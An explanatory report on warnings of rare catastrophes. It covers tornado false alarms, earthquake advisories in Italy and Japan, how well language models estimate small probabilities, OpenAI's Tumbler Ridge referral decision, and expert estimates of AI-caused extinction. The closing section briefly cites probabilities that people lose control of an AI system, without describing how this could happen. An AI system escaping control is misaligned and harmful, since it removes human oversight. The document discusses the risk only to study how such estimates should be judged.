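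Other experiments suggest that people's response to a rare outcome depends on how they learn its odds. In 2004, Hertwig and colleagues had people choose between gambles. Those who read a description of the odds gave too much weight to rare outcomes, while those who learned the odds by sampling gave them too little, partly because many never saw the rare outcome at all. An overseer starts with a description, such as "2 in 100", and then gains experience as repeated warnings pass without a catastrophe. The same person might overreact at first and underreact a year later, so a display that works in a one-hour experiment could fail in daily use.

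Rare events are also harder to spot. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An overseer who checks hundreds of false alarms could miss the real case in the same way, even after opening the patient's record. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues reduced these misses by giving people short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. Hospitals could run similar practice on past cases, outside the live system so that it adds no false alarms.

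## Public warnings of tornadoes and earthquakes

Decades of public warnings about natural hazards let researchers study how people respond to repeated false alarms when their lives are at stake, which laboratory studies can't do. About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. Japanese officials now issue earthquake advisories even though they expect a very large earthquake to follow only about one in a hundred of them.

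### Tornado warnings and the cost of false alarms

A US tornado warning covers a stated area for a stated period, usually less than an hour. The National Weather Service counts it as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in that area during that time. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false alarms, which equals 1 minus the positive predictive value (PPV).

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher. The comparison adjusted for tornado strength, warning time and other factors. But it included no data on how people responded to warnings, so some other difference between the areas could explain the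 extra casualties.

In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (*False Alarms and Missed Events*, 2015) found that people who thought tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less. Those with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter in response to a hypothetical warning. Both missed tornadoes and false alarms damaged trust, so forecasters can't protect it just by issuing fewer warnings.

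For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people between 2008 and 2010 and asked what they had actually done in response to a recent tornado or tornado warning in their county. The calls were made within about a month of each of 17 events. Where a county's false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

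Yet most residents thought false alarms were rare. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2, although more than half of warnings were false alarms in most of the areas. Their ratings didn't predict the actual false alarm ratio or how they responded to warnings. A ratio that people don't perceive seems unlikely to change their behaviour so much, though they may have become less responsive without keeping count. The 804 people also lived in only 17 places, so anything else that made people in a few of those places slower to shelter could look like an effect of false alarms. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result.

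In four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (*Cry Wolf Effect?*, 2019) did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings. On average, about 88% of the warnings in participants' counties had been false, but participants guessed 39%. The actual percentage did not predict whether they had acted on a warning. People who believed that false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who follow warnings closely notice more of the false ones.

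| Study | False alarms | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | True ratio in the area | Deaths and injuries | More casualties where the ratio was higher |
| Ripberger and colleagues | Perceived accuracy | Answers about a hypothetical warning | Less trust and less action when people saw more errors |
| Trainor and colleagues | True and perceived frequency | Actions in the past month | Less action where the true ratio was higher, no effect of perceptions |
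| Lim and colleagues | True and perceived frequency | Remembered actions | No effect of the true ratio, slightly more action when people perceived more false alarms |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain why the last two studies conflict. Allowing for sampling error, Lim and colleagues' figures imply that a 10-point rise in the true ratio changes the odds of acting by between −6% and +15%, which excludes Trainor and colleagues' estimate of −18%. But the studies used different methods. Lim and colleagues counted collecting supplies as acting, relied on older memories and compared counties within one region, where nearly every county had a high ratio. For about 30% of their participants, every local warning in five years had been false. If people stop responding once the ratio passes, say, 60%, a study of places where it is mostly above 80% would miss the effect.

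People also mean different things by a false alarm. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, while 35% described a warning issued without good reason. Lim and colleagues found that people mostly felt relief and gratitude after a false alarm. In their study, 58% said it would make them more likely to follow the next warning, although 38% said they would second-guess the next one.

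The disagreement matters because forecasters have to set a threshold for issuing warnings. Lim and colleagues advise them to warn when in doubt. Simmons sees merit in reducing false alarms, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. The article reports that forecasters had raised their threshold without becoming more skilful. As a result, false alarms fell, but forecasters missed more tornadoes and gave people less notice. Simmons and Sutter had found that false alarms and shorter notice affect casualties by about the same amount, so trading one for the other may not reduce casualties.

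These warnings are also right far more often than the suicide and sepsis alerts discussed earlier, since about a quarter of them come true. Hospital staff may not tolerate a PPV of 1% even though householders tolerate one of 25%.

### How a first earthquake changes the odds

Nobody can predict the time and place of a large earthquake, but each earthquake can trigger others nearby. Most of these are smaller. Occasionally a larger one follows, and seismologists then relabel the first as a foreshock. They can't tell beforehand which earthquakes are foreshocks, so they estimate how often a larger one follows.

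In California, roughly 1 earthquake in 20 is followed within days by a larger one nearby. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-point increase in magnitude (the Gutenberg–Richter law). The chance that a magnitude 7 earthquake is followed by one of magnitude 8 or more is therefore about a tenth of 1 in 20, or 0.5%. Real forecasts add up the influence of every recent shock and account for local faults, but the resulting probabilities are usually similarly small.

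A low chance of an earthquake can still be far above normal. If a town has a destructive earthquake once every 200 years on average, the chance in an ordinary week is about 0.01%. A series of small shocks might raise it a hundredfold, to about 1%. An official could then truthfully tell the town that the danger is a hundred times higher than usual, or that there is a 99% chance that nothing will happen this week. Some people who heard only the first statement would leave their homes, and most people who heard only the second would do nothing.

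An official should give both the ordinary and the current probability for the same period, such as 1 in 10,000 in a normal week and 1 in 100 this week. As with the suicide warnings discussed earlier, a ratio such as "a hundred times higher" can't justify any particular precaution without the absolute risk. "99% likely not to happen" gives the absolute risk but omits the increase, so residents have no reason to behave differently from last week.

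The extra risk also fades quickly. The rate of triggered earthquakes falls roughly in proportion to 1/(*t* + *c*), where *t* is the time since the first shock and *c* is a short delay, here about an hour. Suppose the chance of a great earthquake is normally 0.1% a week and a first shock raises it to 1% for the coming week. The risk would then be spread like this:

| Period after the first shock | Chance of a great earthquake |
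|---|---|
| First day | 0.57% |
| Rest of the first week | 0.43% |
| Second week | 0.23% |
| Fourth week | 0.15% |
| An ordinary week | 0.10% |

More than half of the week's risk falls on the first day, so a forecast that takes a day to prepare would miss most of it. The risk in the second week is much lower, but still about twice the normal level.

### L'Aquila: when "unlikely" became "no danger"

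In early 2009, a long series of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. A local technician alarmed people with unofficial predictions based on measurements of radon gas. On 31 March, a day after a magnitude 4.1 shock, the government's advisory commission on major risks met in the city. Its scientists considered a large earthquake unlikely but did not rule one out.

In a television interview before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national civil protection department, gave the public a more comforting message. He said there was no danger and that the small shocks were favourable because they released energy. This was wrong, since small earthquakes release far too little energy to prevent a large one, and they make another earthquake more likely. He also agreed with the interviewer that people should relax with a glass of wine.

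Early on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. Many local families customarily went outdoors after a strong shock, and relatives of some victims later testified that the official reassurance had persuaded their families to stay inside that night.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter, accusing them of assessing the risk carelessly and giving false reassurance. Many news reports wrongly suggested that they were accused of failing to predict the earthquake. In October 2012, a court convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014, an appeals court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in November 2015.

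The scientists reasonably thought a large earthquake was unlikely. By the rule of thumb above, the magnitude 4.1 shock alone implied a chance of about 1 in 3,000 that one of magnitude 6.3 would follow within days, though the rest of the series would have raised that chance. At that probability, evacuating a city of about 70,000 people would have been very hard to justify. But spending a night in the car after a strong shock is a small inconvenience for a family, and for people in a weak stone building it could be worthwhile even if the probability of a large earthquake was very low. De Bernardinis's statement discouraged people from taking this precaution as well as from evacuating.

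After the disaster, the Italian government asked an international commission of seismologists how well earthquakes could be forecast. They reported in 2011 that short-term methods sometimes show a risk 100 to 1,000 times the long-term average, but that the chance of a large earthquake usually stays below 1% a day. They recommended that governments publish such probabilities regularly and decide in advance what to do at each level. Otherwise, officials have to invent a response during a crisis, under pressure to calm people down.

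### Japan's one-week advisories

On 9 March 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off Japan's northeastern coast. Two days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and the tsunami that followed killed nearly 20,000 people. The government later created two systems, with responses set in advance, that tell the public when an earthquake has made a much larger one more likely. One covers the Nankai Trough, a long fault zone off the southern coast, and the other covers the coast of Hokkaido and Sanriku in the north.

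| First earthquake | Area covered | Stated chance of a great earthquake within a week |
|---|---|---|
| 8 August 2024, magnitude 7.1 | Nankai Trough: 707 municipalities | "Relatively higher" than normal |
| 8 December 2025, magnitude 7.5 | Hokkaido and Sanriku: 182 municipalities | About 1% |
| 20 April 2026, magnitude 7.7 | Hokkaido and Sanriku: 182 municipalities | About 1% |

No great earthquake followed during any of the three weeks. The main message in August 2024 gave no percentage, though the Meteorological Agency's background material said that worldwide, a great earthquake follows one of this size within a week about once in several hundred cases. Officials said the December advisory for the northern coast was not a prediction and put the chance at about 1% (AP, 2025). *Earthquake Advisory* (2026), an explainer on the Japanese news site Nippon.com, also gives the ordinary weekly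 chance of 0.1%, so readers can see that the risk was ten times higher than usual but still small.

The government asked people to carry on with daily life but take extra care for a week. It asked them to check their emergency supplies, be ready to flee at once, and keep cash, identification and essential medicines with them. It did not ask people in the covered areas to evacuate.

#### What people did

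The best evidence comes from online surveys of 9,400 people across Japan, taken within days of the first two advisories and reported in *令和６年８月の南海トラフ地震臨時情報発表に伴う住民の反応と課題* (Yasumoto 安本, 2026).

| | August 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Heard about the advisory, nationwide | 81% | 59% |
| Checked food and water, in the covered area | 21% | 28% |
| Checked that furniture was secure, in the covered area | 9% | 16% |

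*The last two rows count only people who had heard about the advisory.*

Fewer people heard about the second advisory, probably because the agency issued it at two in the morning. After both advisories, most people who heard did not take even these easy precautions. One reason may be that "carry on as normal" and "take special care" are hard to combine. In another survey, three months after the August advisory, 33% of people in the covered area said they had wondered whether it was really all right to live as usual, and 26% said they had not known exactly what to do. Naoya Sekiya, another University of Tokyo researcher, told Jiji Press in *8割認知も2割「行動せず」 南海トラフ臨時情報* that the permission to carry on may have made a stronger impression on people than the warning. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida cancelled a trip abroad because of the August advisory.

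People who were already prepared responded most. In the covered area, 68% of those who had secured most of their furniture checked it again, but only 3.5% of those who had secured none did so for the first time. Of the people who had stored water for a disaster, 35% bought more, compared with 10% of those who had none. Yasumoto concludes that the advisory widened the gap between the prepared and the unprepared.

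The effect on travel was larger. Of 598 people with trips planned during the August week, 36% changed or cancelled them. The share was 38% for trips to prefectures in the Nankai zone and 32% for trips elsewhere, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Some people apparently avoided places the advisory didn't cover. In December, outside the summer holidays, only about 1% of those who had heard the advisory changed any travel or leisure plans.

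Local governments were unsure too. Of the 571 municipalities that answered the Cabinet Office's survey *南海トラフ地震臨時情報を受けての防災対応に関するアンケート結果* (2024), 5 issued evacuation notices and 30 opened shelters, which was more than the national government had asked for. Jiji Press' *市町村「制度認知せず」12% 南海トラフ臨時情報* (2024) reports that some local officials called the national response excessive, while others urged the government not to fear false alarms.

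The advisories did teach people about the system. In a survey by Miyagi Prefecture (宮城県), *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報に関する東北大学（災害科学国際研究所）との協働調査* (2026), 27% of 8,892 residents said they had understood what such an advisory meant before December, and 49% said they understood it afterwards. They answered through a digital identity app, so they may not be typical of the prefecture, and they were recalling in January what they had known a month earlier.

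### End dates, graded actions and public reviews

#### A fixed end date

Each Japanese advisory ends after one week unless another earthquake changes the situation. The end date limits how long the disruption lasts, and it means officials don't have to declare the danger over, which no seismologist could honestly do. Officials chose a week as a compromise between the declining risk and the public's tolerance for restrictions, partly because surveys suggested people would accept them for about that long.

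An advisory's end date can mislead people if they take it for an all-clear. Jiji Press's *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (2026) reports that when the April 2026 advisory ended, a Cabinet Office official said that a major earthquake was still possible and that residents should keep preparing for one. The same article gives a 90% chance of an earthquake of about magnitude 8 off Nemuro, in eastern Hokkaido, within 30 years. If that risk is constant, it is about 0.15% in any one week, even without an advisory. The 30-year figure is the right one for deciding on precautions that last for decades, such as bolting a bookcase to the wall, while the one-week figure is for those that people can't keep up for long, such as sleeping in their clothes.

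An AI advisor could end its warnings in the same way. A sepsis alert covering the next four hours should show when it expires, and then either disappear or give a new estimate. It should not leave the nurse to guess whether an old warning still applies or whether silence means the patient is safe.

#### Actions that match the probability

The Nankai system issues a higher level of warning when an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more breaks part of the fault zone. Based on worldwide records, the chance of another one nearby within a week is about 7%. At that warning level, the government asks people who could not escape a tsunami in time to leave the coast for the week. The thresholds below are invented, but they show why the recommended action should change with the probability.

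| Precaution | Action threshold | Ordinary week (0.1%) | Northern advisory (1%) | Higher Nankai warning (7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep shoes and a torch by the bed | 0.05% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sleep dressed and ready to run | 0.5% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Leave the coast for a week | 5% | No | No | Yes |

The thresholds would differ between households. An elderly person who lives on the beach and walks slowly gains more by leaving than a family on a hill, and might sensibly go at 1%. The northern advisory states its probability, so people can use it to decide when their own situation justifies ignoring the standard advice. The phrase "relatively higher" risk, used in August 2024, was much less helpful for making that decision.

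#### An account afterwards

Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody officially tells the public when a US tornado warning was a false alarm, or why. People have to work out for themselves whether the forecaster made a mistake or gave a reasonable warning of a tornado that didn't occur.

At the end of each advisory, Japan's government explains what has and hasn't changed, then publicly reviews the response. After the August 2024 advisory, the Cabinet Office promised prompt joint press conferences with the Meteorological Agency and diagrams showing how the recommended actions differ from everyday preparation (*南海トラフ地震臨時情報(巨大地震注意)発表を受けての防災対応に関する検証と改善方策*, 2024). It surveyed local governments and residents again after each northern advisory. The review published in June 2026, *北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報の発表に伴う防災対応について（4月20日三陸沖を震源とする地震）*, includes plans to help local governments publicise the system and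 to keep reconsidering its name.

These reviews can improve the wording and the response, but three weeks without a great earthquake can't show whether the 1% is accurate. If the figure is right and the northern coast has one advisory a year, there is a 61% chance that residents will go through the next 50 years without a great earthquake following any advisory. The surveys so far cover people's reactions to their first few advisories, so it is still unknown how many will prepare to evacuate after the twentieth.

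## Current AI systems as sources of warnings

The suicide and sepsis models discussed earlier learned from records of which people later had the event. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, will give a probability for almost any disaster a user asks about, whether or not such records exist. That makes it tempting to use as an advisor where nobody has built a specialized model. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that its estimates can help rank cases, but there is almost no evidence that the small probabilities it gives are accurate.

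### Forecasts of everyday events

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket about events whose outcomes were already known. The models received only the question, without web search or market prices, and answered with a probability. The paper graded these answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

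On questions settled after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Assigning every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of events that happened, would have scored about 0.216. The models' forecasts therefore added a little information, and newer Claude versions did no better than older ones. The newest of the four came out in February 2026, and current models with access to the news may do considerably better. The questions also weren't about rare events, since the 0.216 score implies that the less common answer was right about 32% of the time.

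In the study, the Claude models did worse on prominent events than on obscure ones when the events were newer, but at least as well when they were older, probably because the models had read about the older events in training. Catastrophes tend to become famous, so a developer who tests a model on well-known past disasters may mostly be testing its memory.

Researchers disagree about whether models' forecasts are usually too high. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that on prediction markets, leading models give probabilities that are higher than the observed frequencies. Models that reason at length are worse calibrated, apparently because deliberation raises their confidence without adding evidence. But *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in models' probabilities for football results. Home wins, draws and away wins are all fairly common,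 so good calibration on them is weak evidence that models would be well calibrated on a risk of 0.1%.

### Medical risks

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested two older models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama, on a range of prediction tasks without training them on the outcomes. The models often ranked cases well, but their risk scores were consistently too high or too low for a given task. The median calibration error was 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.17 for Llama. This error is calculated by grouping cases with similar stated probabilities, comparing the average probability in each group with the share of cases that had the event, and averaging the gaps. An error of 0.17 means the probabilities were off by about 17 percentage points on average, which would make them useless for an event with a base rate of 1%.

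A hospital with its own records of outcomes can correct a consistent error, as Walsh and colleagues did with their suicide model. *MedJev* (2026), a test of language models on medical decisions, stresses the need to check calibration on local patients, particularly when the outcome is more or less common among them than in the model's training data.

More capable models still had trouble. *TRIAGE* (2026) compared language models with specialized ones on five sets of patient measurements taken at irregular times. It measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. Without special training, GPT-5.1 was 7 points behind a specialized model on one set and 47 points behind on another, a set of intensive care records for predicting sepsis. Another general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, had an average calibration error of 0.239.

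*TRIAGE* then trained a language model on these tasks. Its calibration error was 0.180 after learning from worked examples, but fell to 0.038 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers. Developers can therefore fix poor calibration if they have outcomes to train on. An average error of nearly 4 percentage points may be acceptable for a 30% risk of death, but it is far too large for a risk of 0.5%.

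Instructions can also change a model's risk estimates. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (2025) tested an instruction meant to steer how models treat missing laboratory tests. Doctors often skip a test because the patient is stable, so a missing result tends to be a good sign. With the instruction, smaller models lowered their risk estimates, while larger ones raised them, even for stable patients. A hospital that rewords its instructions therefore has to check the model's calibration again.

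### Why small probabilities are hard to check

If an event has a true rate of 0.1%, 1,000 cases yield one event on average. If a test of that size finds exactly one event, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. An advisor's estimate of 0.1% could therefore be right, five times too low or thirty times too high, and checking it precisely would take far more cases.

| True rate | Average events in 1,000 cases | Cases needed to measure the rate to within half | Cases needed to measure it to within a fifth |
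|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 140 | 860 |
| 1% | 10 | 1,500 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 15,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 150,000 | 960,000 |

*Approximate, for 95% confidence and independent cases. "To within a fifth" means, for example, between 0.08% and 0.12%.*

All these cases need to have received about the same stated probability, so the 3,000 questions in Li and colleagues' test could not have settled the matter even if every one had concerned a rare event. Cases that share a cause, such as patients in the same epidemic, carry less information than independent ones, so even more of them are needed. Developers also replace their models every few months, and each new version needs its own check. A hospital can run the new version on old records if the model wasn't trained on them.

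The usual scores are insensitive to errors in probabilities this small. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and a model always forecasts 1%. Its Brier score is 0.00108, compared with 0.00100 for a model that forecasts 0.1%. Its calibration error is 0.009, which looks excellent next to the 0.038 in *TRIAGE*. Yet an overseer who acts on forecasts above 0.5% would act on every case when it would be right to act on none. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, is more sensitive. It nearly doubles in this example, from 0.008 to 0.015, and it is infinite if a model forecasts 0% for an event that then happens.

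One way around the shortage of events is to split a rare event into more common steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does this for a different problem, estimating how often a language model will produce a very unusual output. It multiplies together the chances of reaching each step once the previous one has been reached. Four steps with a probability of 18% each give about 0.1%, and a few hundred cases are enough to check each step roughly. Errors also multiply, so if each of the four estimates is a fifth too high, the final figure is about twice what it should be.

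### Confidence in words

Many users will read a model's description of a risk instead of a number. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested how well nine models put another system's forecast into words. Each model received 100 sample probabilities from the forecast and chose one of seven terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same term when asked again, but they often used a stronger term for a lower probability than for a higher one, or left some terms unused. They did much worse at describing how uncertain a forecast was. The results also varied with the subject, such as floods or restaurants, and giving the models the exact figures did not solve the problem.

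The nine models included GPT-5.4, but most were small, and the lowest likelihood tested was 5%. The paper also cites Jackson and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. An advisor on catastrophes would constantly face both conditions. The experiments on wording showed that people also misread verbal labels, so an advisor should copy the number from the forecast instead of letting a language model paraphrase it.

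A model's stated confidence is somewhat informative. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, the share of correct predictions rose from 49.8% in the lowest-confidence group of forecasts to 73.1% in the highest. Stated confidence was useful for ranking forecasts, but the figures did not match the chance of being right. A 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues, which Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite, found that models reported an average confidence of 94% in their explanations, regardless of how good the explanations were.

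Models also differ greatly in how often they answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave a figure of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If each model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, Astra would give about 24 wrong answers and Argon one or two.

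This test measures factual recall, not risk forecasting. A model may have learned a fact in training, but nobody knows yet whether a patient will develop sepsis tomorrow. A model that rarely guesses at facts could still estimate a risk at 5% when it is 0.5%. Guessing at facts affects forecasts indirectly, because a model that invents a base rate will build its estimate on it. An advisor should therefore look up base rates in a named source, where the overseer can check them.

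If a hospital has a specialized model with a track record there, the probability should come from that model, though a language model can still help by summarizing the patient's notes. If no specialized model exists, a language model's estimate may be good enough to decide which cases a person reads first, but displaying it as "0.3%" would imply a precision that nobody has tested.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

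AI companies also run warning systems on their own users. Software scans conversations for signs of planned violence, and employees decide what to do about the flagged conversations. One such decision concerned a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

Over several days in June 2025, the user described scenarios of gun violence. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, according to a letter to Canada's AI minister from O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations, and some urged senior managers to contact the police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's standard for referring a user to the police was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and its leaders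 judged that the conversations did not meet it. The company banned the account without telling the police.

On 10 February 2026, the user, aged 18, killed eight people at home and at a local school, then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. The journalist Mark Follman later read large parts of both accounts and found them far more disturbing than the public had known. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that OpenAI did not answer Follman's question about whether its systems had ever flagged the second account.

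#### The new referral rule

O’Leary's letter, dated 26 February, promised closer contact with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. It also described new referral criteria, which let reviewers refer a user who may be about to commit violence even if the conversation doesn't mention a target, a means and a time. O’Leary wrote that under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

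OpenAI had made this change "several months ago", and Global News asked the company exactly when. Because the letter came only 16 days after the attack, the looser criteria must have been in force before the attack. OpenAI could therefore have applied them to accounts it had already reviewed. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has since asked the company to re-examine a year of flagged messages. According to The Logic, Solomon said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told him reassessments were under way.

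OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the process. Software flags a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. Investigators assess the most serious cases against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult ones. The company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. This standard has hardly changed, but investigators can now infer such a risk from less explicit evidence.

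In October, OpenAI also announced milder responses. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation that shows a fixation on violence, and that OpenAI may pause a user's account if this happens several times.

#### Referrals, lawsuits and proposed laws

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company did not give the number of users or conversations behind the figure, a figure for an earlier quarter, or the number of arrests. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore calculate the PPV of a referral or tell how much the new criteria raised the number. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026 counts government requests for data and 126,597 reports about child safety, but has no count of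 referrals for violence. The company has promised a safety report in early 2027 covering July to December 2026.

Two cases show how much a referral's value depends on what the police can find out for themselves. OpenAI reported a Florida man who had described plans to kill his former girlfriend. Police visited the woman, who had kept many of his harassing and threatening messages. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years' probation, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report based on USA Today. In Brazil, police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. According to Rijo, the farmer spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received only the farmer's side of the conversation. The police in Florida also received only the user's messages. Without the chatbot's replies, an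 investigator can't easily tell whether someone was making a plan or, say, writing a story with it.

Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats when Altman apologized to the town in April (The Next Web, *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police*, 2026). In March, the family of a girl whom the attacker severely injured had sued OpenAI. British Columbia announced its own suit in California in September, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The attorney general also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). In October, OpenAI went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents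 about the case (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) urged Canadian ministers to bring chatbots under a planned online harms law, and the legal clinic CIPPIC argues that companies need enforceable duties because voluntary promises are too weak. A legal duty would make it harder for a company to ignore a threat quietly. But if the law punished only missed threats, companies would have a strong incentive to refer doubtful cases, since false alarms would burden the police and users rather than the companies.

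#### Hindsight and the missing denominator

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in experiments in the 1970s that people who know how events turned out tend to think the outcome was easier to foresee than it was. Some employees wanted to call the police eight months before the attack, so hindsight does not explain their concern. Whether calling would have been right depends on how many other accounts looked just as alarming and led to nothing, a number OpenAI has not published.

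Suppose a police visit has a one in ten chance of preventing an attack that would kill eight people. If one in 1,000 such accounts leads to an attack, police have to make about 1,250 visits to save one life. Many people would accept that if a visit meant a short conversation, and fewer would if it meant a search or an arrest. If one in 100,000 accounts leads to an attack, saving one life takes 125,000 visits.

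The right comparison is with accounts that reached the same stage of review, not with every account the software flags. Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year for violations of all kinds, so an AI company can't treat every ban as a possible attack. Accounts that lead a dozen employees to debate calling the police must be far rarer, and the risk among them could be much higher. OpenAI could count these accounts, but finding out what happened to the users would be harder and would require help from the police.

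#### What one case can show

A single missed attack proves that the system's sensitivity is below 100%, but it can't show where the threshold should be. It can also reveal faults in how the company handled a warning. One fault was that the company required explicit evidence of a plan, even though people can carry out an attack without mentioning a plan in the conversation.

Another was the time horizon. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so it was not imminent in June 2025 in the ordinary sense of the word. Even if reviewers had known that the user would attack within eight months, on a date they couldn't predict, the chance for any given week would have been only about 3%. A rule that covers only imminent danger can therefore miss a person who is very dangerous over a year. OpenAI's published rule still has this feature. A second, slower procedure, such as reviewing the case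 again after a month, could cover such people.

The ban blocked that account, but it also made a second review harder because the company lost track of the user until after the attack. In June, the company had to choose between a ban, which warned nobody who could help, and a call to the police, for which it had a high standard. An intermediate step, such as asking a local mental health service to check on the user, would have had a lower threshold than a police investigation.

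According to Associated Press (2026), the police had dealt with the user over mental health before. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reports that they had also gone to the family's home after the user started a fire. OpenAI knew about the conversations and the police knew about the fire, but neither could weigh the two together. If the two pieces of evidence were independent and each had raised the odds of an attack tenfold, together they would have raised the odds a hundredfold. It is impossible to know whether the police would have acted on a referral or could have prevented the attack. Sharing more cases at this earlier stage would also put the private conversations of many harmless people into police files.

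## Estimating catastrophes that have no precedent

A hospital can check a sepsis model against its last thousand patients, but there is no comparable record for checking a warning that an engineered virus will start a pandemic or that people will lose control of an AI system. An advisor can still state a probability for these catastrophes, though experts disagree about whether it would mean anything.

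AI experts and skilled forecasters disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which members of both groups tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

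### Whether to give a number at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these estimates. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a trusted model of how the event would come about, or a record of good judgement. Car insurers have past cases. Scientists lack them for large asteroid impacts, so they use a model. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones, and calculate the energy needed to darken the sky and ruin harvests. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find neither comparable cases nor a reliable model.

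A forecaster's good record doesn't help much either, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction. The usual scores also barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it takes about 100 million forecasts to show that the perfect forecaster is better using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score. The numbers are this large partly because only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%. A test of only rare events would need far fewer cases, but nobody has even a few dozen comparable catastrophes.

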